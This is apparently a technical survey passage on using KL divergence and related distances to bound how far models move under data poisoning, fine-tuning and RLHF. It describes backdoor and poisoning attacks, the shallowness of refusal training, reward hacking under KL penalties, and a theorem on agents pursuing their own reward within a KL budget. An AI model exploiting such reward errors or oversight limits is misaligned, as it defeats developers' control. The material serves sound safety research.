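For example, a drone's altimeter might read too high by an unknown offset. The developer estimates the offset from 100 calibration records, each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 5 metres. With a flat prior, the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the average error, say 2.0 metres, with a standard deviation of 5/√100, or 0.5 metres. If an attacker raises ten of the records by 5 metres each, the posterior mean rises to 2.5 metres. The table also shows the effect of doubling the posterior's standard deviation.

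| Posterior after the change | Original first | Changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 2.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.50 nats | 0.50 nats |
| Mean 2.0, standard deviation 1.0 | 0.32 nats | 0.81 nats |
| Mean 2.5, standard deviation 1.0 | 0.44 nats | 1.31 nats |

When the original posterior comes first in the KL divergence, moving the mean and widening the posterior gives a smaller divergence than moving the mean alone, because the wider posterior still gives the old values a fair probability. An attacker could therefore partly hide a shift by making the data noisier. Putting the changed posterior first prevents this. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025) remark in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* that the divergence may be larger with the narrower distribution first, but by the formula they print, it is larger with the wider distribution first.

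For the Mexican loans, the poisoned posterior has a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 12.43, so its standard deviation is about 3.2. If both posteriors are roughly Gaussian, the shift of 10.99 means that KL(original ‖ poisoned) is at least 6.0 nats, whatever the width of the original posterior.

The same threshold becomes stricter as the dataset grows. With 10,000 calibration records, raising a tenth of them by 5 metres still moves the mean by 0.5 metres, but the standard deviation is now 0.05 metres and the divergence is 50 nats. The size of each alteration also matters. In the set of 100, raising one record by 50 metres moves the mean as far as raising ten by 5 metres, so a limit on the number of altered records does little to limit the divergence unless the specification also limits their values or the model discounts outliers.

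If the developer collected a second, independent set of 100 untampered records, the divergence between the two posteriors would average 1 nat. A limit of 0.5 nats therefore keeps the attacker's influence below ordinary sampling variation.

Random variation in training can also change an approximate posterior. Alvey and colleagues train several neural networks to estimate the same posterior under identical conditions and compute the KL divergence between every pair. Large values indicate unreliable training, but small values do not show that the estimates are accurate, since all the networks may share an error. A developer could use the same comparison to choose a poisoning threshold, because unpoisoned training runs would exceed a limit set below their usual divergence.

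### Changing the units

If the developer recorded the altimeter's offset in centimetres instead of metres, some distances between the original posterior and the shifted one would change, even though the drone and the evidence would be the same.

| Distance between the two posteriors | Offset in metres | Offset in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.50 nats | 0.50 nats |
| 1-norm | 0.77 | 0.77 |
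| 2-norm | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| ∞-norm | 0.45 | 0.0045 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.5 | 50 |

A density measures probability per unit, so changing the unit from metres to centimetres makes the density a hundred times lower and its range a hundred times as wide. KL divergence depends on the ratio of two densities, so the units cancel. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) state in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that KL divergence stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters, such as replacing a positive weight with its logarithm.

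The p-norm distance between two posteriors is the p-norm of the difference between their densities. Multiplying one parameter by a multiplies this distance by a^(1/p − 1). The factor is 1 for p = 1, so the 1-norm and total variation don't depend on the parameter's units. The 2-norm does, so the same two posteriors could fail a limit of 0.1 in metres and pass it in centimetres. This makes the 2-norm a poor choice for posteriors over weights.

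### When training returns a single setting

Ordinary training returns one setting of the weights, which can be treated as a distribution that puts probability 1 on a single point. For two different settings, the KL divergence is infinite in either order and the total variation distance is 1, so both treat the slightest change to the weights as the largest possible change. The density formula for KL divergence is undefined here because such a distribution has no density.

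A developer could surround each setting with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The KL divergence between two settings' distributions is then ‖w − w′‖²/(2σ²), as for noisy images, but its value depends heavily on σ. For settings 1 apart, it is 0.5 nats if σ is 1 and 50 nats if σ is 0.1. Wasserstein distance needs no noise, because for two single settings it equals the ordinary distance between them.

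A related problem arises when a developer knows the posteriors only through samples. Two lists of sampled weight settings usually have no setting in common, so the KL divergence between them is infinite even when both come from the same posterior. The developer has to fit densities to the samples first, as Carreau and colleagues did with variational approximations when they measured one of their attacks.

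### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simple family, such as independent Gaussians for all the weights. It usually measures closeness by D(Q‖P(W | d)), where Q is the approximation. By Bayes' rule this equals

E_Q[ ln Q(w) − ln( P(d | w) P(w) ) ] + ln P(d)

where E_Q is an average over settings drawn from Q. The last term, ln P(d), is usually intractable, but it doesn't depend on Q and so doesn't affect which Q is best. The rest requires only samples from Q, which are easy to draw. Huggins and colleagues say that practitioners put the approximation first largely for this convenience. With the posterior first, computing the average would require samples from the very distribution that the developer is trying to approximate.

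Putting Q first in the divergence tends to make the approximation too narrow. Suppose two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and Q treats them as independent. If Q also had standard deviations of 1, it would give substantial probability to settings where one weight is high and the other low, which the posterior nearly rules out. The divergence penalises this heavily, so the best Q has standard deviations of 0.44.

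Huggins and colleagues approximated the posterior of a small regression with two correlated coefficients. The posterior's standard deviation in its widest direction was 0.93. An approximation that treated the coefficients as independent matched the means to within 0.01, but its standard deviations had an error of 0.73. Including the correlation in the approximation reduced that error to below 0.01.

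Checking a specification on such approximations can give the wrong answer in either direction. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, suppose poisoned data raise both weights by 1. The KL divergence is then 0.53 nats between the true posteriors but 5.3 nats between the approximations. If one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the divergence between the true posteriors is 10 nats, but between the approximations it is still 5.3. With a limit of 6 nats, the second attack would pass the check even though it violates the requirement.

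### A small divergence with a large error

Even when the KL divergence is computed accurately, an approximation with a small divergence may have a very different mean and variance from the posterior. Suppose a posterior puts 99 per cent of its probability on a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the remaining 1 per cent close to 1,000. If an approximation keeps only the Gaussian, KL(approximation ‖ posterior) is 0.01 nats, but the posterior's mean is 10 and its standard deviation is about 100.

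Huggins and colleagues prove that an approximate posterior's mean and variance can be arbitrarily wrong despite a small KL divergence, even for distributions with a single peak. The divergence can stay below 0.9 nats while the mean is wrong by any number of posterior standard deviations, and below 0.12 nats while the true variance is any number of times the approximate one. They note that the divergence of a variational approximation from the exact posterior can easily range from 1 to nearly 500 nats.

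Putting the posterior first detects the error in the example above, where the KL divergence is then about 5,000 nats, but it doesn't work in every case. Huggins and colleagues construct other pairs in which the Rényi divergence of order 2, with the posterior first, is below 0.4 even though the mean and variance are again arbitrarily wrong. The KL divergence in the same order can't exceed this Rényi divergence, so it is also below 0.4.

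All these examples rely on heavy tails or on a small amount of probability far from the rest. For two Gaussians with KL divergence D, the means differ by at most √(2D) times the standard deviation of the second distribution, so a limit of 0.02 nats keeps the shift to at most a fifth of a standard deviation. An ordinary posterior with plenty of data is often close to Gaussian, so the danger is much smaller than the theorems alone suggest.

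Huggins and colleagues propose limiting the Wasserstein distance instead, defined here as the square root of the smallest mean squared distance that probability must move to turn one posterior into the other. If this distance is at most ε, the posterior means differ by at most ε, and so do the two posteriors' standard deviations for each weight.

Computing this distance directly is usually infeasible, so Huggins and colleagues bound it using the Rényi divergence of order 2 and the spread of the approximation, both of which a developer can estimate. This bound can be very conservative. On a standard test problem about coaching effects in eight schools, where the natural scale is about 10, the bound was 15 although the error in the means was only 0.14. A poor parameterisation of the same problem gave a bound of 983, so the method at least distinguished a bad fit from a usable one.

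Wasserstein distance has the same units as the parameter. This helps with the altimeter, where a limit of 0.2 metres has an obvious meaning, but helps less with a neural network, whose individual weights have no natural scale. If only the mean offset matters, the developer can limit the change in the mean instead.

### KL divergence in PAC-Bayes bounds

In most of these uses, another distance could replace KL divergence. An exception is PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limit a model's error on new data. They use KL divergence because it arises in the theorem's proof.

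The developer chooses a distribution P over weights before seeing the training data and a distribution Q afterwards. Q is often an approximate posterior, but it can be any distribution. A standard form of the theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every Q satisfies

kl( training error, true error ) ≤ ( D(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Both errors are averages over weights drawn from Q, and kl is the two-outcome divergence used earlier to limit rare harms. With 10,000 examples, a training error of 2 per cent and δ = 0.05, the theorem gives these limits:

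| D(Q‖P) | Highest possible true error |
|---|---|
| 10 nats | 3.0% |
| 100 nats | 4.8% |
| 1,000 nats | 15% |

KL divergence enters through an inequality that holds for any function g of the weights:

E_Q[g] ≤ D(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(g)]

The proof takes g to be n times the kl between a setting's training error and its true error. For any setting chosen in advance, the average of exp(g) over possible training sets is at most 2√n. Because P doesn't depend on the data, the same holds for the average over P, and the inequality carries the result over to a Q that does depend on the data. No smaller penalty could replace D(Q‖P) in the inequality, because some choice of g makes the two sides equal or arbitrarily close. Researchers have proved similar bounds with other divergences by starting from different inequalities.

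The theorem also fixes the order of the arguments as KL(Q‖P), where Q is the distribution chosen after training. If Q is a single setting of the weights and P has a density, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless, which is why these bounds apply to randomised models.

Huang says that a smaller KL term tightens the bound, an effect he traces to a 1999 paper by McAllester. His slides also describe a training method that adjusts the variances and correlations of the weights to tighten a PAC-Bayes bound for attacked inputs. He reports that the method improved robustness both on its own and combined with TRADES.

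A specification that limits D(Q‖P) therefore limits overfitting. It doesn't protect against poisoning, because the theorem assumes that the training examples come from the same source as the new data.

### From weights to predictions

Very different weights can give identical predictions. If a developer swaps two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, the network computes the same function. It also computes the same function if the developer multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. The KL divergence between two posteriors concentrated around such equivalent settings may be hundreds of nats, although no user could tell the models apart.

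The opposite cannot happen. To produce an averaged prediction for an input x, imagine drawing weights w from the posterior and then a label y from P(y | x, w). The clean and poisoned models differ only in the first step. In the ratio between their probabilities for the pair (w, y), the factor P(y | x, w) cancels, so the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs equals the divergence between the posteriors. Discarding w and keeping only the label cannot increase it. Hence, for every input,

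D( P(Y | x, d′) ‖ P(Y | x, d) ) ≤ D( P(W | d′) ‖ P(W | d) )

The same argument works for total variation and max-divergence. The bound also covers a whole series of labels if the model draws its weights once and uses them for every input.

Limiting the posterior's KL divergence from the clean posterior therefore also protects against backdoors, whatever trigger the attacker chooses. If the clean model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.02 on an image with a sticker, and KL(poisoned ‖ clean) is at most 0.05 nats, then by the two-outcome inequality the poisoned model gives that label a probability of at most 0.078.

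A limit on the KL divergence between posteriors is probably unattainable for a large network. If the posterior treats ten million weights as independent Gaussians, and poisoning moves each mean by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 500 nats, even though the predictions may hardly change. It therefore makes more sense to limit the change in predictions for a deep network, and to use limits on the posterior for models with a few meaningful parameters.

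Huggins and colleagues show that the Wasserstein distance between posteriors can also bound the difference between their predictions. If the predicted distribution changes by at most C per unit of distance between weights, a Wasserstein distance of ε between posteriors changes the averaged prediction by at most Cε. The bound also holds for a single setting of the weights, where KL divergence is infinite. A small enough C is hard to find for a deep network, because a small change to early weights can grow from layer to layer.

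In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) require the most probable label to stay the same when an attacker alters up to a set number of training records, and possibly the test input. Their method averages the predictions of classifiers trained on random subsamples of the data, with noise added to inputs and labels. They bound an f-divergence between the random training sets that the clean and the poisoned data would produce, and use no distance between weights. Training and prediction cannot increase this divergence because they only process the data further.

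The simplest case uses subsampling without noise. With 10,000 records, of which 10 are poisoned, a random draw of 100 records with replacement has a 90.5 per cent chance of containing no poisoned record. Each such draw is just as likely when the data are clean, so the total variation between the two distributions of training sets is at most 0.095, and the top label is safe if it leads by more than 0.19. Rose and Oprea's theorem extends this reasoning to other f-divergences by grouping the subsamples and averaging the bounds for the groups.

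They favour Rényi divergences for noisy data, which are easy to combine across independently noised records. This guarantee seems more practical for a large classifier than a limit on its posterior, although the developer has to train many models. It covers altered records but not inserted or deleted ones, so it would not directly cover the attack on the loan data.

### Attacks on Bayesian models

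Carreau and colleagues choose a target posterior and search for the deletions and copies of data points that minimise D(target‖poisoned). They put the target first because each step of the search then needs only samples from the target, while the reverse order requires its density. The attacker knows the data and the form of the model, and may make only a limited number of changes.

In a dataset of 404 Boston house prices, changing about 7 per cent of the records lowered the posterior mean of the coefficient for the number of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8. The posterior for the house-age coefficient hardly changed, as the attackers intended. Removing duplicates is an imperfect defence because real datasets contain legitimate duplicates and the attack also works with deletions alone.

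An attack can do more damage even as it moves the posterior away from the attacker's target. In one of their comparisons, a simulated regression with 100 records, a cruder attack kept pushing the slope down after it had passed the target value of zero. Beyond 30 changes, the attacked posterior's KL divergence from the target rose while the slope kept moving further from the truth. A defender should therefore judge an attack by the posterior's distance from the clean posterior, not from the attacker's target.

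Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, object that KL divergence makes the attacker specify the entire target posterior, when the goal is usually to change one or two quantities. They replace it with maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between the averages that two distributions give to any function in a chosen class. With a suitable class, its square is simply

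Σ_j ( E_target[h_j(w)] − E_poisoned[h_j(w)] )²

where each h_j is a quantity the attacker cares about, such as one weight or the benefit of one decision over another. The distance can be zero even if the two posteriors differ in every other respect. Naveiro and colleagues report that deleting a handful of records can reverse a decision.

They add that a defender can also use the method for auditing. For the loan trial, the natural requirement would be that no set of 20 changes reverses the sign of the estimated benefit. This requirement is weaker than a KL limit on the whole posterior but closer to what the policymaker needs. The search is a heuristic, so failing to find a harmful set of records doesn't prove that none exists.

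Limits on the posterior do not protect against attacks on the input, because such attacks leave the posterior unchanged. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) studies attacks that change an input by at most a set amount in 2-norm. To move a single predicted quantity, such as the mean, the attacker minimises its Euclidean distance from a target value. To reshape the whole prediction, the attacker minimises D(target‖induced), where the induced distribution is the model's prediction for the changed input.

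On California house prices, a change of size 0.2 cut the typical distance between the predicted mean and the attacker's target from 2.27 to 0.36. In the attack on whole predictions, a change of the same size reduced the average KL divergence from the target from 4.00 to 0.82 nats. Results on two other datasets were weaker. For building energy use, a change of 0.5 reduced the divergence only from 31.5 to 15.8 nats. In a test on wine ratings, attackers who didn't know the network's architecture were nearly as successful at moving a predicted value as those who did.

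Arce and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty estimates of a Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits. The network is normally confident about digits and uncertain about letters, which it has never seen, so a user can discard the uncertain predictions. A change of size 0.5 made the network so uncertain about digits that this filter became nearly useless. Making it confident about letters was harder, but a change of the same size still nearly removed the difference in uncertainty between digits and letters.

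## Limits on how far a language model may move

A language model is also a classifier, with one label for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. It predicts a distribution over these labels, draws a token from it, adds the token to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that ends the answer. A specification can therefore limit the distance between two models at each token or over whole answers. The reference distribution usually comes from the model before a change such as fine-tuning, and the tested distribution comes from the model after it.

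### From one token to a whole answer

Let π be the tested model, π₀ the reference, y an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and s_t the prompt plus all tokens before position t. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum:

ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) = Σ_t ln( π(y_t | s_t) / π₀(y_t | s_t) )

The average of the left side over answers drawn from π is the KL divergence between the two models' answers. On the right side, hold the text s_t fixed and average over the next token. The result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at s_t. Averaging over the texts that π produces then gives the chain rule:

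D(π‖π₀) = E_π[ Σ_t D( π(· | s_t) ‖ π₀(· | s_t) ) ]

If a model's KL divergence from its reference is 0.05 nats at every token, the total over 200 tokens is 10 nats. At 10 nats, a harm that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference can reach a probability of 0.76, so a per-token limit that looks strict can still let a rare harm become likely over a long answer.

For long answers, total variation barely differs between a large change and a larger one, because it never exceeds 1, whereas KL divergence adds up across tokens. Suppose every token is a coin toss that is fair under the reference and lands heads 65.7 per cent of the time under the tested model. The KL divergence per token is 0.05 nats and the total variation is 0.157. Between 200 and 400 tokens, KL divergence doubles from 10 to 20 nats, while total variation rises only from about 0.98 to about 0.999.

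The KL divergence summed over an answer does not show which tokens it comes from. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training changes a model's distribution mainly over the first few tokens. Suppose a safe model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning cuts this to 10 per cent without changing any later distribution. The KL divergence is 3.8 nats, all of it at the first token. Averaged over 200 tokens, this is 0.019 nats per token, so the model meets a limit of 0.05 on the average even though it now rarely refuses. A specification meant to preserve refusals should limit the divergence at each token separately.

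*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) varies the KL budget, the allowed divergence from the aligned reference model, between training examples. Examples that a critic scores higher get a smaller budget. In the training loss, though, the budget becomes a weight on the KL term, so a developer still has to measure whether the fine-tuned model stays within it.

### Estimating the divergence from sampled answers

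Nobody can sum the KL divergence over all possible answers, because there are infinitely many. The simple estimator samples answers from the tested model and averages their log-ratios. The estimate is correct on average, but log-ratios vary widely between answers and can be negative, although the divergence cannot. In the coin example, the log-ratio of a 200-token answer averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4.4. For 20-token answers the average is 1, and about one answer in five gives a negative estimate.

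Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce this noise by using the chain rule. They still sample answers, but at every position they compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions and add up the results. The estimate is still correct on average, is never negative, and has a variance no larger than that of the simple estimator. In the coin example every position contributes exactly 0.05, so a single answer gives 10. With real models some noise remains, because the divergence at each position depends on the preceding text, which differs between answers. The extra computation is small, since a language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary anyway.

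The exact sum also captures rare tokens better. Suppose a harmful first token has a probability of 0.001 under the tested model and one in a million under the reference. The simple estimator misses it in 999 answers out of 1,000. The exact sum at the first position always includes the token's 0.0069 nats, although it does not measure what the model would have written after that token.

Much training software instead uses a remedy that John Schulman proposed in 2020, which adds π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. This term averages zero and keeps every estimate from being negative, for the same reason that the adjusted terms of the KL sum are never negative. But it becomes very large when the tested model produces an answer that the reference gives far more often.

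Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The table shows the estimates from one continuation per prompt.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6.76 nats | 0.16 |
| Exact divergence at each position | 6.76 nats | 0.11 |
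| Schulman's | 6.28 nats | 2.54 |

The exact sums cut the variance by about half, so a developer needs about half as many answers for the same precision. Schulman's estimator should also average 6.76, but its average came out lower, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. When they replaced the weight of 1 on its extra term with the best weight, Schulman's estimator did no better than the simple estimator.

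They also trained 18 models with the simple estimator and 18 with the exact sums. Models trained with the exact sums made up 76 per cent of those with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. Noise in the estimate therefore affects training as well as the final check, because training uses the estimate to keep the model near its reference.

### When only the top probabilities are visible

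If an outside tester can see only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, they can merge all the others into one "other" category and compute the distance over the resulting categories. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the top 20 tokens to save memory. They also try a coarser version that separates only the sampled token from all the others.

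Merging labels cannot raise KL divergence or total variation, so a value computed on merged labels is a lower bound on the value for the original labels. It can prove that a model exceeds a limit, but not that the model stays within one.

For total variation, the tester can still limit the error that merging introduces. The hidden tokens add at most the smaller of the two "other" probabilities, so if both models leave 0.01 to them, the true total variation is at most 0.01 above the visible one. KL divergence has no such limit. Suppose the visible probabilities agree exactly, but a harmful hidden token has a probability of one in a million under the reference and 0.005 under the tested model. The visible KL divergence is zero, but the true one, with the tested model as the first argument, is at least 0.039 nats and grows without limit as the reference probability of that token approaches zero.

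### The KL penalty in learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The reward model makes mistakes, and training can exploit them, so developers commonly subtract a KL penalty and maximise

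E_π[ R(y) ] − β D(π‖π₀)

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible model under this objective. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives

R(y) − β( ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

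and therefore π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β). The reference probabilities stay in the formula, and each unit of reward multiplies them by a fixed factor. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats π₀ as a prior and the reward as evidence, which makes π* the posterior. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising the KL divergence from π to π*.

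However, a KL penalty does not set a limit on how far the model can move from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives harmful answers a total probability of one in a million, the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, and all harmless answers have a reward of 0. If the reward model mistakenly gives harmful answers a reward of 1, their odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰ and their probability becomes 0.022. With a reward of 2, the factor is e²⁰ and the probability is 0.998. A developer who needs a limit has to measure the divergence and raise β until the divergence falls below that limit.

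The penalty uses the KL divergence with the tested model as the first argument, which is the better order for restraining rare harms. This order also keeps the probability of an answer at zero if it is zero under the reference model, whatever the answer's reward.

### How trust regions came to use KL divergence

Developers also limit how far a model moves in a single reinforcement-learning update. They usually update the model using answers from a slightly older version of it, which are a reliable guide only while the two versions remain close. Trust-region policy optimisation, which Schulman and others introduced in 2015, keeps the updated model within a limited distance of the older version.

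Qi and colleagues restate the theorem behind the limit on KL divergence. The true improvement in reward is at least the estimate from the old data minus a penalty proportional to TV², where TV is the largest total variation between the old and new models' choices in any situation. By Pinsker's inequality, TV² is at most half the KL divergence, so limiting KL divergence also limits the penalty. KL divergence therefore began as a substitute for total variation, the distance in the theorem. One practical advantage of KL divergence is that it is smooth where the two distributions coincide, while total variation has a kink there.

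For language models, Qi and colleagues derive a penalty of 2ξT(T − 1)TV², where T is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, ξ is the largest absolute reward, and TV is the largest total variation distance at any token. With 200 tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty is 79,600 × TV². The average reward cannot fall by more than 2, so the bound is uninformative unless TV is below 0.005. Keeping the penalty to 0.1 would require TV below 0.0011. Guaranteeing that through Pinsker's inequality requires a KL limit of 0.0000025 nats.

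Proximal policy optimisation, the standard successor, uses the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the sampled token instead of computing either distance. It stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues object that this restrains the wrong changes. The table shows the calculations for two of their examples, with all other tokens merged into a single category.

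| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | Total variation | KL, old version first | KL, new version first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 nats | 0.036 nats |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 nats | 0.43 nats |

Ratio clipping can block a rise in a rare token's probability yet allow a fall in a common token's probability that is nineteen times as large. DPPO instead blocks updates that would push an estimated KL divergence or total variation further past a threshold. This makes sense for stable training, but a safety engineer might still prefer ratio clipping if the rare token begins a harmful answer.

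In one experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Methods without a trust region eventually collapsed. DPPO remained stable and reached nearly perfect rewards with either KL divergence or total variation. The collapse came mainly from updates that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a poor answer. These made up at most 0.5 per cent of all updates, and blocking them was enough to stabilise training.

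Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace the abrupt block with a smooth penalty, which is a squared 2-norm distance weighted by how much better or worse than average each answer was. On competition mathematics, it did better than penalties based on KL divergence or total variation. For DPPO, they use a threshold of 0.15. The theorem's penalty could be nearly 1,800 at that threshold, so a trust region of this size is a rule of thumb with no guarantee.

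A chi-squared penalty, which divides the squared change in each token's probability by the old probability, often made training collapse when it used low-precision arithmetic. Yao and colleagues trace this to rare tokens, whose ratios of new to old probability can become very large. Tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8 per cent of those that one of their models sampled. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) nevertheless recommends limiting the variance of this ratio, which amounts to a chi-squared limit, because all smooth f-divergences take the same quadratic form for small changes. Yao and colleagues reply that such a penalty can give rare tokens unlimited weight in the gradient. The quadratic approximation fails when a change is large relative to a rare token's probability, even if the change is small in absolute terms.

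These comparisons measure stability, rewards and accuracy on mathematics problems, so they cannot show which distance best prevents harmful answers. They do show that fine-tuning can be stable without KL divergence.

### Reward against KL divergence

The best-known evidence on how far a model can safely move from its reference comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its numbers are dated because they come from models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work still starts from its formulas.

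Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of D(π‖π₀), these curves fitted the gold scores:

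best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. If the curves hold that far, best-of-n loses all its gains when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

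This supports a KL limit for one training method with one reward model, but it does not give a threshold that applies to others. Reinforcement learning reached its peak at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n did, and Gao and colleagues warn against using the divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise. They add that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

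A KL limit alone can permit a much larger increase in rare harms than a particular sampling method can cause. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats from the original model. It cannot make any answer more than a thousand times as probable, so a harm with a probability of one in a million under the original model rises to at most 0.001. A KL limit of 5.9 nats alone would allow that harm a probability of 0.48.

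Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score at a given KL divergence did not improve. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although they caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer can get the same protection as the penalty gives by measuring the divergence and stopping training when it reaches a chosen limit.

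*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in the square root of KL divergence fit about as well as the formula, so the exact shape remains uncertain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. A developer therefore can't determine a safe KL limit from the size of a dataset.

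### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL limit can work at all when the reward is wrong. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of an answer and X is the error. The answer to their question depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. If it falls more slowly than any exponential, the error has a heavy tail.

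Suppose that, for answers from the reference model, the error in the reward exceeds any number t above 1 with probability 1/t³. A new model behaves like the reference, except that it draws a fraction 10/t of its answers from those with an error above t. Its average reward rises by more than 10. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. As t increases, this fraction shrinks faster than the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for these answers grows, so the divergence approaches zero. A model can therefore obtain any amount of false reward within any KL limit above zero.

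Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error in the reward has a light tail, a small KL divergence permits only a small change in average reward. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t). Moving probability 10/t onto outputs with an error of about t raises the average error by about 10. This requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large t is.

The model in the heavy-tailed example is still very close to its reference, so a tight KL limit still restricts harm, but a higher reward is no longer a reliable sign of improvement. Kwa and colleagues show that the average reward can go to infinity while usefulness gets no better than the reference model's, provided that usefulness has a light tail. They also prove that if V and X are independent, both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty enough makes the average usefulness as large as desired.

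To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 30,000 random token sequences and for 16,000 texts that a chat model wrote mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for texts with extreme rewards. If a model output the highest-reward text from this search 1 per cent of the time, its KL divergence from the chat model would be 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only 0.026.

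This suggests that heavy tails were not a problem for these two models, but it leaves open how larger models behave. The favourable theorem also assumes independence, which probably does not hold in practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They add that developers can use a light-tailed or bounded reward function to prevent the failure that heavy tails cause.

### Staying close to an imitator

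A KL limit can also fail because of its reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study an agent that must stay close to a model trained to imitate trusted people. (This is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who criticised near access-freeness.) Training the imitator can make D(people‖imitator) small, and the limit keeps D(agent‖imitator) small. Even together, these do not bound D(agent‖people), because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

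Suppose an imitator is modeled on people who never take some dangerous action. The imitator can't be sure that they never take it, so it gives the action a probability of 0.01. The divergence of the people from the imitator is then only 0.01 nats. An agent identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable way the people might behave and gives more weight to shorter programs. Any such program can be altered by adding an instruction to behave as before until some event E first occurs, and then to pursue the agent's reward. Before E occurs, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the added instruction is k bits long, the imitator therefore assigns the altered programs at least a 2^(−k) share of its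 belief. Once E occurs, an agent can pursue its reward while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator to at most k bits.

An instruction of 1,000 bits corresponds to a KL divergence of 693 nats. By the chain rule, a limit of 0.05 nats per token allows an agent that much divergence after about 14,000 tokens. More training data helps very little. It increases the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

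The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within the budget but does not show that training would find it, and no computer can run the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned an agent with a KL penalty relative to Mixtral, a large open language model. They found that Mixtral seldom assigned very low probability to simple behaviour and that the agent exploited this. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and say that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

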